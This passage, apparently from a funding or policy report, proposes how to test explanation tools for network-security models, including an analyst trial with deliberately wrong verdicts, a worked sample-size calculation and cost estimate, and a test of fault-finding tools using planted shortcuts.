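A project on explanations for network products should be able to state in advance what result would count as failure. For a tool meant to help analysts, this requires a trial comparing the decisions of working analysts who see only the model's verdicts with those of analysts who also see explanations. The trial must include some wrong verdicts. The researchers should report missed attacks separately from false alarms, along with the model's own accuracy, the time per alert and how often analysts opened the explanation.

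Such a trial needs more people than most studies so far have had. Suppose analysts who see only a wrong verdict miss 46 percent of the attacks it clears, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 31 percent when a better explanation is present. The usual formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people per group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

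The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the risk of a false positive at 5 percent and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. With 0.46 and 0.31, n is about 160. If each analyst judged one such case, the trial would need about 320 analysts, nearly twice as many as in Bono's and 29 times as many as in the Sandia team. Giving each analyst several wrong verdicts would reduce the number of analysts needed, but they would learn to distrust the model if there were too many.

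Recruiting and paying 320 analysts would be affordable. If each analyst cost $500 for a session, the total would be $160,000, about a fifth of the smallest project that AI Forge expects to fund. Persuading employers to release that many analysts would be harder, and there a government that runs its own security operations centres has an advantage over any university or small vendor.

A tool meant to find faults in a model should be judged by how many it finds. The researchers could plant several kinds of shortcut in a model and count how many an engineer finds with and without the tool in the same number of hours. The engineer should have only the access a real user would have. A method that needs the model's gradients may be excellent for a vendor, but it should not win funding on the promise of helping buyers.

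In either case, the team should publish its test data and its failures. If 320 analysts do no better with an explanation than without one, other buyers and funders need to know, and a vendor that had paid for the trial would have had a strong incentive not to tell them.
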